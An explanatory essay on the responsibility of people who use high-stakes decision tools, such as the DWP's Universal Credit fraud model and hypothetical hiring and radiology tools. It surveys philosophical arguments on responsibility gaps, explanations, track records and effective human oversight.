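# How much explainability, performance and training responsible use of high-stakes decision tools requires

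## What are decision tools, explicability and responsibility?

A decision tool is software that scores, classifies, ranks or recommends to help someone decide about a person or choose a course of action. Some decision tools use machine learning to derive their rules from past cases, while others apply a checklist that a person wrote. Judges use them to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend, doctors to interpret scans, and benefits departments to detect fraud. People in these posts hold an authority-bearing role, meaning that their decisions bind or seriously affect others. How well must the tool perform, how intelligible must it be, and how much must its user know before it is fair to hold that user responsible for the decision?

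### A flagged claim

A decision tool might flag a benefits claim as probable fraud, leaving an officer to decide whether to suspend the payment. Paying a fraudulent claim would lose public money, but suspending an honest one could leave the claimant unable to pay rent. The officer's screen shows the words "high risk" and the claimant's file, but doesn't explain how the file relates to the rating.

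The officer, who decides using the tool's output, is the user. The claimant is the decision subject. The department, which put the tool to use under its own authority, is the deployer, and whoever built the tool is the developer. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, uses nearly the same categories, adds the regulator, and points out that one person or body can fill several roles. A department that builds its own software is both developer and deployer.

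Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run a similar system. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of December 2025, describes a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of fraud when a new claimant asks for an early payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. Unlike the officer in the example, this employee sees no risk rating and does not know that the model picked the case. The department also mixes in requests from a control group. It entered "N/A" under "required training".

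The department once had a harsher policy, since dropped, of automatically suspending payments when its software marked an account as suspicious, according to Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*. In October 2026 it said in answer to a parliamentary question that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). In the same year, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported a trial of a model that helps choose which claims staff will review. The two statements are consistent if a review does not count as a fraud investigation.

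### What the officer can lack

The tool may not be good enough. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment from July 2025, reports that the department's model is about three times more effective than random selection at identifying fraud risk. How good that is depends on how common fraud is. If, hypothetically, 3 in every 100 randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, a threefold improvement would mean that 9 in every 100 flagged requests were fraudulent and the other 91 came from honest people. The average can also hide differences between groups. DWP found that the model flagged requests from some age groups more often and that those flags were less often correct, so it decided to retrain the model.

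The department counted a flag as correct when an officer then refused the payment, so the tool's score included any mistakes the officers made. Hiding the flags from officers helps, because they cannot simply agree with the model if they do not know which cases it flagged.

A performance standard is a stated limit on how often, how badly and for whom a tool may err in a given use. A result such as "three times better than chance" is only a measurement unless somebody has decided in advance what result would be too poor to accept.

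The officer may also lack an explanation, meaning information about why the tool gave this output or how it works in general. Cheon, drawing on earlier work by Burrell, distinguishes several causes: the owner may keep the workings secret, the people concerned may lack the technical background to follow them, or the model may be so complex that even its engineers cannot explain its reasoning in terms a person can understand. Secrecy serves a purpose in fraud control, because an explanation that helps honest claimants can also help dishonest ones. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 fields with redactions in the department's record, all under an exemption for information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. That reason applies much less to the department's own officer than to the public.

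Even with a decent tool and an explanation on the screen, the officer may not know how to use them. The officer may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output when other evidence shows, or would show, that it is wrong, or may make the opposite mistake and dismiss a sound warning. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, which nobody can do reliably without some idea of where the tool fails. Training on the particular tool can teach this, while AI literacy, the general skills and knowledge for the informed use of AI systems, may or may not be enough.

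The department avoids automation bias without any training by hiding the flag from officers. However, an officer who does not know that a model chose the case cannot give that choice less weight for an age group in which the model performs poorly, and cannot tell the claimant why the case was selected.

### Explicability and its neighbours

The term "explicability" entered AI ethics largely through *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), in which a committee of twelve experts looked for common ground among six existing lists of principles. Most of the lists' 47 principles fitted under four headings long used in medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (avoid harm), autonomy (protect people's power to decide) and justice. The committee grouped the rest, which had names such as "transparency" and "accountability", into a fifth principle, explicability. It combines intelligibility,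 which answers "how does it work?", with accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?"

Floridi and colleagues argue that the other four principles depend on explicability. People cannot tell whether a tool does good or harm unless they understand what it is doing. They cannot sensibly choose to hand over a decision unless they know how the tool would act in their place. And if a decision turns out badly, they cannot hold the right people or organisations to account without some understanding of why it did.

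A tool can satisfy one half without the other. The department's record names a senior responsible owner, the head of its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, and withholds the model's architecture, so an outsider learns who answers for the model but very little about how it works. A tool could equally have a scoring sheet that anyone can read but no official who takes responsibility for its mistakes.

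Transparency, explainability and interpretability are often confused. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes them in *AI RMF 1.0*, its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. There, transparency concerns "what happened" in a system, explainability concerns "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it did so and what the output means to the user. Computer scientists often use "interpretable" differently, to describe a model simple enough for a person to follow from input to output without a second program to explain it.

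In the officer's case, transparency would mean that the officer and the claimant can find out that the department uses a model, what data it draws on and how it performed in tests. From an explanation, the officer would learn that this claim scored high because, say, the bank account was a week old and four other claims had the same address. An interpretable model might be a one-page list of points that the officer could add up by hand. A department could publish a great deal about a model whose individual outputs nobody can explain, or explain every flag to the officer and tell the public nothing. NIST adds that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate or fair.

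### Four senses of "responsible"

"The officer is responsible for the suspension" can mean at least four things. It can mean that the officer is blameworthy, so resentment or censure would be appropriate. It can mean that the officer is answerable, meaning able to give reasons for the decision to people with a right to ask for them. It can mean that the officer is legally liable and may have to pay for the harm or face a penalty. Or it can mean only that deciding such cases is the officer's job.

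Suppose the flag was wrong in a way that no officer could have detected. The officer still had the task of deciding and owes the claimant reasons. Blaming an officer who checked everything there was to check seems unfair, but the department may still have to make good the loss. DWP calls having a human make every decision its "ultimate safeguard". This establishes who has the task, but whether that person can also give adequate reasons or deserves blame depends on what they were able to know and do.

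Responsibility includes answerability to the person a decision affects. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that people are responsible *to* somebody as well as *for* something. On this account, a judge who relies on a risk score and cannot say why it pointed towards a longer sentence fails in two ways. The judge does not know what the judgment rests on and has no answer for the defendant. The ethical requirement is that the human can answer, so technical explanations of the software need only be good enough to support that.

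### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, and Coeckelbergh traces both to Aristotle. The control condition is that the act came from the person, who was not forced into it and had enough influence over what happened. The epistemic condition is that the person knew what they were doing. Aristotle lists the instrument among the things a person may be ignorant of, and Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers have neglected that item. An officer who suspends payments because of a score, with no idea what produces it, is ignorant of the instrument.

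Ignorance excuses a person only if it is not their own fault, a usual proviso that Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) include in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*. An officer who skipped the training on a tool cannot plead that nobody explained it, but an officer whose department offered no training perhaps can. How much knowledge responsibility requires is disputed.

When no human meets both conditions, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias named this situation in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer describes in a manual what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault because candles aren't supposed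 to explode.

Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The operator did not command this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings in use. Matthias argues that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

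The benefits officer does not fit this picture neatly, because the department's model only estimates a probability and a person makes the decision. Matthias considered a similar arrangement in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, where a human expert would verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He called this the "trivial solution" and set it aside because the software was meant for places where no expert was available. Two decades later, it is the standard defence of decision tools in public offices. It restores control, at least on paper, since the officer can always decline to suspend, but it does not by itself restore knowledge.

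Lang and colleagues show how a responsibility gap might arise even when an expert makes the decision. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. A diagnostic system, whose record is better than the radiologist's, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. The radiologist defers to the system and orders no biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer. The radiologist had control throughout and a sensible reason to defer, but could not see why the system had classified the tumour as benign.

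Philosophers draw different conclusions from this thought experiment. Some hold that no wrong occurred if the system was well tested and deferring to it was accepted practice. Others, including Ezio Di Nucci, hold that whoever chooses to delegate a task remains responsible for the result. On that view, the officer who follows the flag is as responsible as one who never had a flag to follow, so there is no responsibility gap.

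### Three thresholds

Whichever side is right about the gap, a deployer can help prevent it by setting three thresholds. A performance threshold rules out tools that err too much. An explicability threshold requires that the people concerned be able to find out how the tool works and who answers for it. A user competence threshold keeps staff who do not know how to use the tool from using it.

The levels of explainability, performance and training required probably vary by context. The EU's expert guidelines, as summarised in cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, call for decisions to be as explainable as possible, depending on the context and on how severe a wrong decision would be. *What are the contextual factors?*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more detail and is based partly on research with members of the public. It lists the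 domain, the impact on the individual, the data, the urgency and the audience as influences on which explanation people want. The ICO sets no levels and concedes that there is "no hard and fast rule" on impact.

For the officer, four features of the situation seem to matter most:

- **Stakes.** Suspending a household's whole income is a graver act than holding up one payment for a day.
- **Reversibility.** According to DWP, a claimant whose advance an officer declines may apply again, and the median delay for flagged requests that officers then approved was one day. Back payment cannot undo an eviction.
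- **Time pressure.** An officer with a week can telephone the claimant. The operators of an anti-missile system, one of Coeckelbergh's examples, may have no time to decide anything. Where a decision is urgent, ICO expects people to care more about the consequences and about whether the system is safe than about its reasoning.
- **Audience.** The officer, the claimant and an auditor need different things from an explanation, and there is disagreement over whether the claimant needs one at all. Cheon reports an argument by Robbins that explanations belong with the person using the algorithm, since a refused loan applicant without financial expertise could not judge whether a debt-to-income ratio was a proper ground for refusal. Cheon replies that such an explanation may not be sufficient for the applicant and is still necessary, because the applicant's trust in the decision needs a warrant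 too.

How the thresholds relate to one another remains open. They might be separate minimums, so that a tool that misses one fails altogether, however far it exceeds the others. Or they might trade off. If a flag were wrong only once in ten thousand cases, would the officer still need to know the reason for it? Could a well-trained officer with a full explanation safely use a mediocre tool? And can a clear explanation replace training, or does an officer need training to understand one?

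## What must a person know to be responsible for a decision made with a tool?

Suppose a tool wrongly flags an honest claimant, and an officer suspends the claimant's payments because of the flag. The officer could have refused, so only ignorance could excuse the officer. Much of the dispute about explanations is therefore about how much a person must know to be responsible (the epistemic condition).

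Aristotle's list of what a person can be ignorant of, which Coeckelbergh quotes, includes the instrument, but also what they are doing, whom they are acting on, to what end, and how. Present-day philosophers tend to ask whether the person was aware of the action, its consequences, its moral significance and, on some accounts, the alternatives. The officer largely passes that test. The officer knows that a payment will stop, that the rent may go unpaid and that leaving the payment alone was possible, but does not know that this claimant is honest.

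*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) uses an idea from the philosophy of action to explain how one missing fact can excuse someone who knew a lot. The idea is that people are responsible for an action under a particular description of it. Suppose someone flips a switch to turn on a light and, through an unforeseeable combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour. "Flipping the switch" and "electrocuting the neighbour" describe the same movement, but the person could know it only under the first description and is directly responsible for it only under that one.

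Baum and colleagues' version of the epistemic condition is that a person is morally responsible for a decision only if they are at least in a position to know it under the relevant descriptions. Being in a position to know includes what the person could have realised as well as what they actually had in mind. Baum and colleagues leave open which descriptions are relevant, but suggest that the person's role helps to determine this. For a benefits officer, "cutting off someone who has done nothing wrong" is surely a relevant description.

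### The argument for explanations

Baum and colleagues use this condition to argue that a tool making recommendations in high-stakes decisions should usually give its user reasons for them. By "responsible" they mean that a person can fittingly be blamed or praised.

1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there ought to be a person whom the victim can fittingly blame.
2. If the tool decides alone, there will often be no such person.
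3. So a person should make the decision, with the tool's output as a recommendation.
4. That person is directly responsible for a wrong only if they are in a position to know that they are committing it.
5. Without an explanation of the recommendation, they often are not.
6. A suitable explanation can put them in that position, and an explanation that gives reasons is especially good at it.

One reason for the first premise is that people take more care when others can blame them. Another is justice. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool seems to have a complaint that the victim of a natural disaster doesn't, because people built the tool and chose to use it.

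The second premise is easier to contest, because the people who made or bought the tool could be blamed instead. Baum and colleagues reply that so many people contribute to a tool that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for a particular bad output. Even a well-tested tool can go wrong when the features of a case combine in an unusual way, which its makers may have been unable to foresee. And if they built the least biased tool possible, they seem to have done nothing wrong when it fails somebody. Baum and colleagues do allow that when the stakes are very low, or when an emergency leaves no time for a handover, it may be better to let the machine act and accept the gap in responsibility.

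They support the fifth premise with a story about hiring. Herbert, a human resources manager, is filling a senior post. His tool recommends against April, a Black applicant, because it is biased against Black women. The tool is accredited, so Herbert reasonably believes it has no such bias and follows its recommendation. He knows he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know he is discriminating against her, so he is not to blame for the discrimination.

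An explanation could have changed this. If the screen had shown that race and gender drove the recommendation, Herbert would have known that following it meant discriminating. Even if the bias worked through stand-ins, such as April's college, her hobbies and her postcode, a list of them might have made him suspicious, for instance if he recognised the college as historically Black. In a footnote, Baum and colleagues concede that such a list helps only if Herbert already knows that models can discriminate indirectly. If he does not, the fault may lie with whoever failed to prepare him for the job. A clear explanation cannot replace training here, because Herbert needs training to interpret the explanation.

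### When the user and the tool disagree

In a second version of the story, Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language, and has worked abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive, so a contrary opinion could reasonably make him reconsider. The tool then leaves April out of its top three and gives no explanation.

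Herbert can think of two explanations for the tool's output. The tool may have a bug or a bias, in which case he is right about April. Or it may have picked up a pattern that he missed, for instance that applicants with exactly this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, in which case his reasons for hiring her are together a reason not to. He cannot tell which explanation is true, so he cannot weigh the tool's reasons against his own, and either choice would be arbitrary. Even if he secretly wanted to damage the company, he could not tell which choice would do so. Baum and colleagues conclude that someone in this position cannot guide the decision by any aim, good or bad, and is not directly responsible for it.

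Baum and colleagues argue that frequent agreement between users and tools does not remove the need for explanations. When Herbert, the user in their example, agrees with the tool or has conclusive reasons for his decision anyway, the recommendation changes nothing, and the company could have done without either the tool or him. When he disagrees and his reasons are inconclusive, the recommendation might improve the decision, but without an explanation it also removes the knowledge on which his responsibility depends.

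The first half of the dilemma seems unjustified, because when two imperfect judges agree, each has some reason to be more confident. Herbert, if more confident, might sensibly skip another round of interviews. But the argument doesn't need that half. It depends on whether an unexplained disagreement really leaves Herbert with an arbitrary choice.

### Is a track record enough?

It does not if Herbert knows how often he and the tool are each right. Suppose, hypothetically, that the question has a yes or no answer, that the tool gets it right in 90 cases out of 100 and Herbert in 70, and that their mistakes are independent. They will then disagree in 34 cases. The tool will be right in 27 of those and Herbert in 7, so siding with the tool is the better bet by almost four to one, and there is nothing arbitrary about doing so. (Real mistakes are seldom independent, since the person and the tool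 often read the same file.)

Baum and colleagues accept, in another footnote, that a track record can settle some disagreements, but reply that it does not help when the person and the tool have equally good records. For example, if Herbert and the tool are each right in 80 of 100 cases and disagree in 32, each is right in 16 of those 32. Baum and colleagues also point out that a record is hard to establish for some tasks. Nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The benefits department's fraud model has a similar weakness, because its score was calculated on the assumption that the officers' decisions were correct. In radiology, by contrast, a biopsy can often show later who was right about a tumour.

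The case against explanations is strongest in medicine. In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, a thesis on deep-learning models, Mishra argues that doctors can rely on such models appropriately, and use them accountably, without explanations. For each supposed need for an explanation, Mishra asks whether something else could meet it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues for requiring explanations. It notes that most arguments for explainability start from the people who receive decisions, and adds one based on the needs of the people who make them.

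An overall record can also mislead. Suppose that the tool's 90 correct answers in 100 are an average, and that for applicants like April it gets only 60 right. Herbert and the tool will then disagree on about 46 of every 100 such applicants, and Herbert will be right in about 28 of those cases. He should therefore trust his own judgment when they disagree about such an applicant, although the overall record led him to defer. He needs to know how reliable the tool is in cases like this one, which is much harder to find out than its overall accuracy. Baum and colleagues note that developers often have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, and so cannot easily test for bias against the people who have them.

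Even a detailed track record does not solve the problem in the first version of Herbert's story. If Herbert knows that the tool errs in one case out of ten, he can be responsible for taking that risk with April's application, and to blame if the risk was unreasonable. But he still does not know that he is discriminating. The track record lets him defend his decision under a description that leaves out the discrimination, which is what April has most reason to resent.

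### What the explanation would have to contain

If Herbert needs an explanation, Baum and colleagues recommend the kind that people give each other when they disagree, which sets out the considerations they relied on and how much weight each one had. They use a tool's "reasons" to mean only the information that helped determine its output, without assuming that the software reasons. Herbert can use such an explanation to look for the source of his disagreement with the tool. Its data may conflict with what he believes, for example if he thinks April has more experience than the others and the data show less, or it may treat the same facts differently than he does.

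In Baum and colleagues' example of the latter, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the school, and both Herbert and the tool have this information. In the tool's calculation, the bribe cancels the value of the Yale degree and counts against April's integrity. Herbert, whom they describe as having low moral character, agrees that the bribe cancels the degree's value but counts it in April's favour, because a rich and well-connected family could be useful to the company.

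Now suppose the tool offers a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the output. In this case, the tool would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. Herbert cannot tell from this whether the bribe cancelled a merit, counted as a fault, or both. He could learn which from an explanation in terms of reasons. He might then see that integrity matters more than connections, or he might hire April for her family's money. Either way, the decision would be his own, even if it was a bad one, because he would know what he was doing and others could judge him for it.

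The argument so far shows what a user could do with the right explanation, but its weakest point is that it does not show current methods can produce one. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network may contain no steps that correspond to reasons, and that even if it does, people may be unable to find or understand them. They answer that explanations of human conduct are approximations too, and that a simpler model can imitate the complex one closely enough for cases like the one being decided. LIME, a well-known method, builds a small model that behaves like the original for similar inputs, and then explains the small model.

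But the imitation may be wrong. Mishra calls such explanations, in some sense, the "best guesses" of a second model. Suppose a benefits officer reads that a claim scored high because of a shared address, when the score was mostly due to the claimant's age. The officer checks the address, finds the sharing suspicious and suspends the payment. The officer's belief about the tool is false but reasonable, so it excuses them, and the explanation has reopened the responsibility gap.

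So a method that closes the gap in one case may not close it in another. Herbert may be able to catch crude discrimination with only an accurate list of the inputs that mattered, but to settle a disagreement about the bribe he needs to know how those inputs bear on one another, which the list does not show.

### Knowledge for blame and knowledge for answering

So far "knowing about the tool" has covered several kinds of knowledge. The officer might know that this flag arose because the bank account is new and four other claims share the address. The officer might know how reliable such flags are for claimants of this kind. Or the officer might know what would show that the flag is wrong, such as the address belonging to a hostel, where unrelated people naturally claim from the same building. An officer can know any one of these without the others. For example, a department could tell its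 staff to check the address on every flagged claim against a list of hostels without telling them that the model uses addresses.

Whether an officer is to blame for harming an honest claimant seems to depend most on whether the officer could have found evidence that the flag was wrong. If the file contained a letter from the hostel and the officer did not read it, the officer deserves blame, even with no idea how the model works. If no check within the officer's power could have exposed the mistake, even a perfect explanation of the score would not make the officer blameworthy for missing it. Whether it was reasonable to act on a flag of that quality when the claimant's rent was at stake is a further question, which depends on how reliable the tool is in such cases and whether the officer could have known that.

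If this is right, an explanation matters to blame chiefly because it shows the officer where to look, and often nothing else does that as well. But Baum and colleagues make the stronger claim that in many disagreements the user is directly responsible if and only if a suitable explanation is available. If Herbert could telephone April's former employer and ask whether she is likely to stay, he would have another way to resolve the disagreement.

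An officer needs different knowledge to answer to the claimant. An officer who says "I checked the file and found nothing to contradict the flag" may be cleared of blame, but has not told the claimant why the payment stopped. Coeckelbergh grounds the demand for explainability partly in the people affected, and for him the officer must be able to pick out what is relevant to what the claimant wants and needs to know. The tool must be transparent enough to allow this, and the officer must have the willingness, ability and education to imagine what the claimant might ask. Coeckelbergh suggests that developers and officers ask affected people directly what they want to know. He does not require a complete causal history, since nobody gives one when explaining their own decisions, and he thinks we should probably ask no more of people who use AI than of anyone else.

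Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, asks for much less knowledge and finds many more people responsible. He starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child. The driver was careful and could not have foreseen the accident, but it would still be appalling for him to say that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener holds that a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were at fault. He calls this strict moral answerability.

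Kiener uses an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner to explain why the duty outlasts a blameless failure. A parent who has good reason to take the children to the beach today, but cannot, has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. In the same way, the driver's duty to avoid collisions becomes, after the accident, a duty to do the next best thing, which includes facing the family and answering their questions. It may be enough for him to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Kiener stresses that a person can owe an answer without being able to give a detailed account of what happened.

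Many people meet this standard in accidents that involve AI, so Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He imagines Carol, whose driving software speeds up in clear conditions but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road, and Dan, who has fitted his car with fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither person was at fault, but both must answer for it. The size of a person's contribution may affect how strong their obligation is, but not whether they have one. On this view, the officer, the manager who bought the fraud model and the engineers who built it would all owe the claimant an answer, and none of them could avoid this obligation by blaming the others.

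Kiener's view contradicts Baum and colleagues less than it seems to. They worry that nobody is fittingly to blame, while he argues that many people must answer, and both can be true of the same wrongful suspension. Not everyone accepts strict answerability. The philosopher David Shoemaker, who thinks answerability depends on the judgment behind an action, says explicitly that the lorry driver is not answerable. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive and offers it as the best explanation of what the driver owes the family.

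The lorry driver's short answer would serve the claimant badly. The child's parents know what happened and need to hear that the driver takes it seriously. The claimant wants the money back and needs to know the reason for the suspension to contest it. An officer who knows nothing about the flag can apologise for it but can't give the claimant that reason.

### Ignorance that is the user's own fault

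Ignorance is usually said to excuse a person only when it is not their own fault. This condition rests on the idea of indirect responsibility. A person can be indirectly responsible for an outcome because they are directly responsible for something earlier that led to it, such as their own ignorance. Herbert is not indirectly responsible, because the accreditation gave him good grounds to trust the tool, but he would be if the facts were slightly different.

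Suppose the benefits department sent a note warning that flags on young claimants were often wrong. One officer deleted it unread and later suspended an honest twenty-year-old's benefits. When making that decision, the officer knew as little as Herbert did, but only because of the deletion. Blame for deleting the note carries over to the suspension only if the officer had a duty to read it and a fair chance to do so, and if reading it would have supplied the missing knowledge and probably changed the decision. If the note had been about the software's new menus, deleting it would have been lazy but unrelated to the suspension.

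It is harder to judge an officer whom nobody warned, but who has seen five flags in a month turn out to be wrong after a single phone call. This officer has not ignored any instruction but has had reason to ask what is going on, and the excuse of not having been warned weakens with every further flag that fails. Coeckelbergh is fairly severe about such people. He thinks the judge with the unexplained risk score is guilty at least of morally problematic overreliance, and perhaps of a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility. He adds that blaming the judge is not enough, and that somebody should act to prevent the ignorance.

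Some philosophers require much more for blame, holding that ignorance is blameworthy only if it goes back to a moment when the person knew they were doing wrong. On that view, an officer who deleted the note out of habit, without thinking that it might matter, could be entirely blameless. This seems too lenient for people in positions of authority. Someone who accepts the power to stop a household's income also accepts a duty to learn about the tools they use, so failing to consider whether the note mattered is part of what the officer did wrong. But the duty covers only what the officer is able to learn. If the department withholds the model's error rates, the officer cannot be at fault for not knowing them, and the question becomes whether the department is at fault.

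### Knowing, and being able to act on it

Knowledge is of little use to an officer who can do nothing with it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a team that includes Baum, ask when a person who supervises a system actually reduces the risks that it creates. They answer that the person must meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch does not have it, and neither does someone with a broken stop button.
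- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Sleep deprivation can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to do the job properly.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, and effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Suppose a racist supervises a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He knows what he is doing and has the power to do it, so he is fully responsible, but his intentions make his oversight worse than no oversight.

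Sterz and colleagues set a looser standard for epistemic access than Baum and colleagues do. The person may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, provided they know enough to achieve their purpose. Explanations can help them know enough, as can training, expertise in the subject and a sensible selection of cases to review. Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not fix how much access is enough, because they think it differs between contexts. A strict reading of their definition would also excuse the officer who deleted the warning, since that officer lacked epistemic access at the time of the decision. To hold the officer responsible, which is the right verdict, one has to consider the moment of deletion, when the officer could have read the note and had enough reason to do so.

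The conditions can conflict. Requiring officers to explain their decisions should encourage them to examine cases more closely. But if they have to file a report each time they override the tool, and expect to have no good explanation, they may stop overriding it. Intentions are also hard to shape through design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study that drew on workshops and the psychology of work, accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions and suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

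*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when software narrows their choices. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Each video then stopped, six actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. One group could choose from all six actions. For the other groups, the software greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. In the last round every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one. The participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

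Participants with a single available action felt clearly less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash, and they rated their own understanding and foresight differently. The researchers found no significant differences in felt responsibility between the groups with two, four and six actions. The single-action group made better decisions than the others in the first nine rounds. No other group performed better with the software, so it improved safety only where people had nothing to decide except whether to reject its one suggestion, and people almost never rejected everything it offered.

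For the benefits officer, this suggests that software can rule out some bad options without making the officer feel like a bystander, as long as a real choice remains. But the study measured how responsible people felt, which can be far from how responsible they were, as the last crash shows. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, no participant had the causal power to prevent it, yet those with several buttons to choose from still felt responsible. They may also have been thinking of earlier crashes, which were more frequent in the groups with more options. If a choice of buttons is enough to make people feel responsible, a deployer could produce the feeling with buttons that do nothing. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

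### When explanations move the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations can make it harder for people to blame the right person. They focus on post-hoc explanations, which a tool provides after reaching its output and which need not reveal the whole process.

How much people blame someone depends largely on that person's reasons for acting. Software that presents reasons can therefore seem to act for reasons, and people may blame it instead of the humans behind it. Lima and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people blamed AI systems about as much as human judges for bail decisions.

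Blame can also shift to the decision subject. Suppose a bank's software tells an applicant that more collateral would have secured the loan. This sounds empowering, but it also suggests that the applicant controlled the outcome, even though they did not write the rule and may have no way of finding the collateral. Since developers largely decide what an explanation shows, they can exploit both effects to keep attention away from their own choices.

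In their one paragraph on users, Lima and colleagues write that users have power over decision subjects but are subject to the developers' choices, and may take the developers' share of the blame because they are closest to the harm. An explanation on the screen could make this worse for the benefits officer. After a wrongful suspension, the department can say that the officer was shown the reasons, even if they were too vague to act on or misdescribed the model. The officer would then seem to have met the epistemic condition when they had not.

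It is uncertain how likely this is. Lima and colleagues base their conceptual argument on studies of blame in general, and do not report an experiment comparing how people assign blame with and without an explanation. The drone study is only loosely relevant because it varied the choices, not the explanations. Its participants did readily assign some responsibility to the software, which Faas and colleagues take as a sign that people were treating it as a moral agent.

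The worry does apply to the advice of Baum and colleagues, who want tools to present their outputs in the form people use to justify themselves to one another. They say that a tool's "reasons" are just inputs that made a difference, but a busy officer may forget this. Lima and colleagues recommend interpretable models where possible, explanations that do not emphasize the algorithm's role as an agent, and tests with the tool's users and the people it will affect. Some of this is a matter of wording. "These three entries raised the score" gives the officer the same information as "I consider this claim suspicious for three reasons", and leaves less doubt about who is making the decision.

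## If a tool is reliable, does it still have to be explainable?

Herbert, the hiring manager, could sensibly defer to a tool he knew was better than he was at judging applicants like April. Some philosophers generalise from cases like his and think that once a tool is reliable enough, nobody has to know how it produces its outputs, even when the stakes are high. Some opponents reply that a correct decision can still wrong the person it affects if nobody can give the reasons for it. Others doubt that accurate but opaque tools lead to correct decisions once people have to work with them.

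### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing how they work. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of paracetamol. People have trusted it for decades, though researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. That trust rests on clinical trials and institutions. A drug regulator's approval would do little to earn the public's trust if people thought the regulator had no interest in patients' safety.

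In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that to explain a recommendation, a system or the expert who relies on it must connect the recommendation to a model of causes in the field and to the field's principles. Medicine often has no such model. In those cases, London thinks it is unwarranted to put explainability ahead of accuracy, because doing so would lead to missed diagnoses and needless tests. Suppose that among 1,000 people with a certain cancer, an explainable tool finds 900 cases and an opaque one finds 940. A hospital that insisted on the explainable tool would leave 40 more people undiagnosed.

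London's conclusion covers only fields where people lack knowledge of causes. Much of a benefits department's work is different because it applies rules that people wrote. If a household doesn't qualify because its savings exceed the legal limit, officers can find the reason by reading the rule.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque tools with reliabilism, a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if the process behind it usually gives true results. On this view, you can learn the temperature from a good thermometer without knowing any physics, and a doctor can be justified in trusting the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system recommends. Stefan Buijsman explains in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that reliability in this sense depends not only on test scores but also on how people built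 and maintain the system, and on whether experts regard its inputs as a sensible basis for the conclusion. A program meant to detect criminality from photographs of faces would fail this standard even if it scored well in a test, because experts do not think that faces indicate criminality.

Adding this condition means accepting a small part of the other side's view, because applying it requires knowing that the program uses faces, which is already a rudimentary kind of explanation. But no one has to know how the program combines what it finds in the faces.

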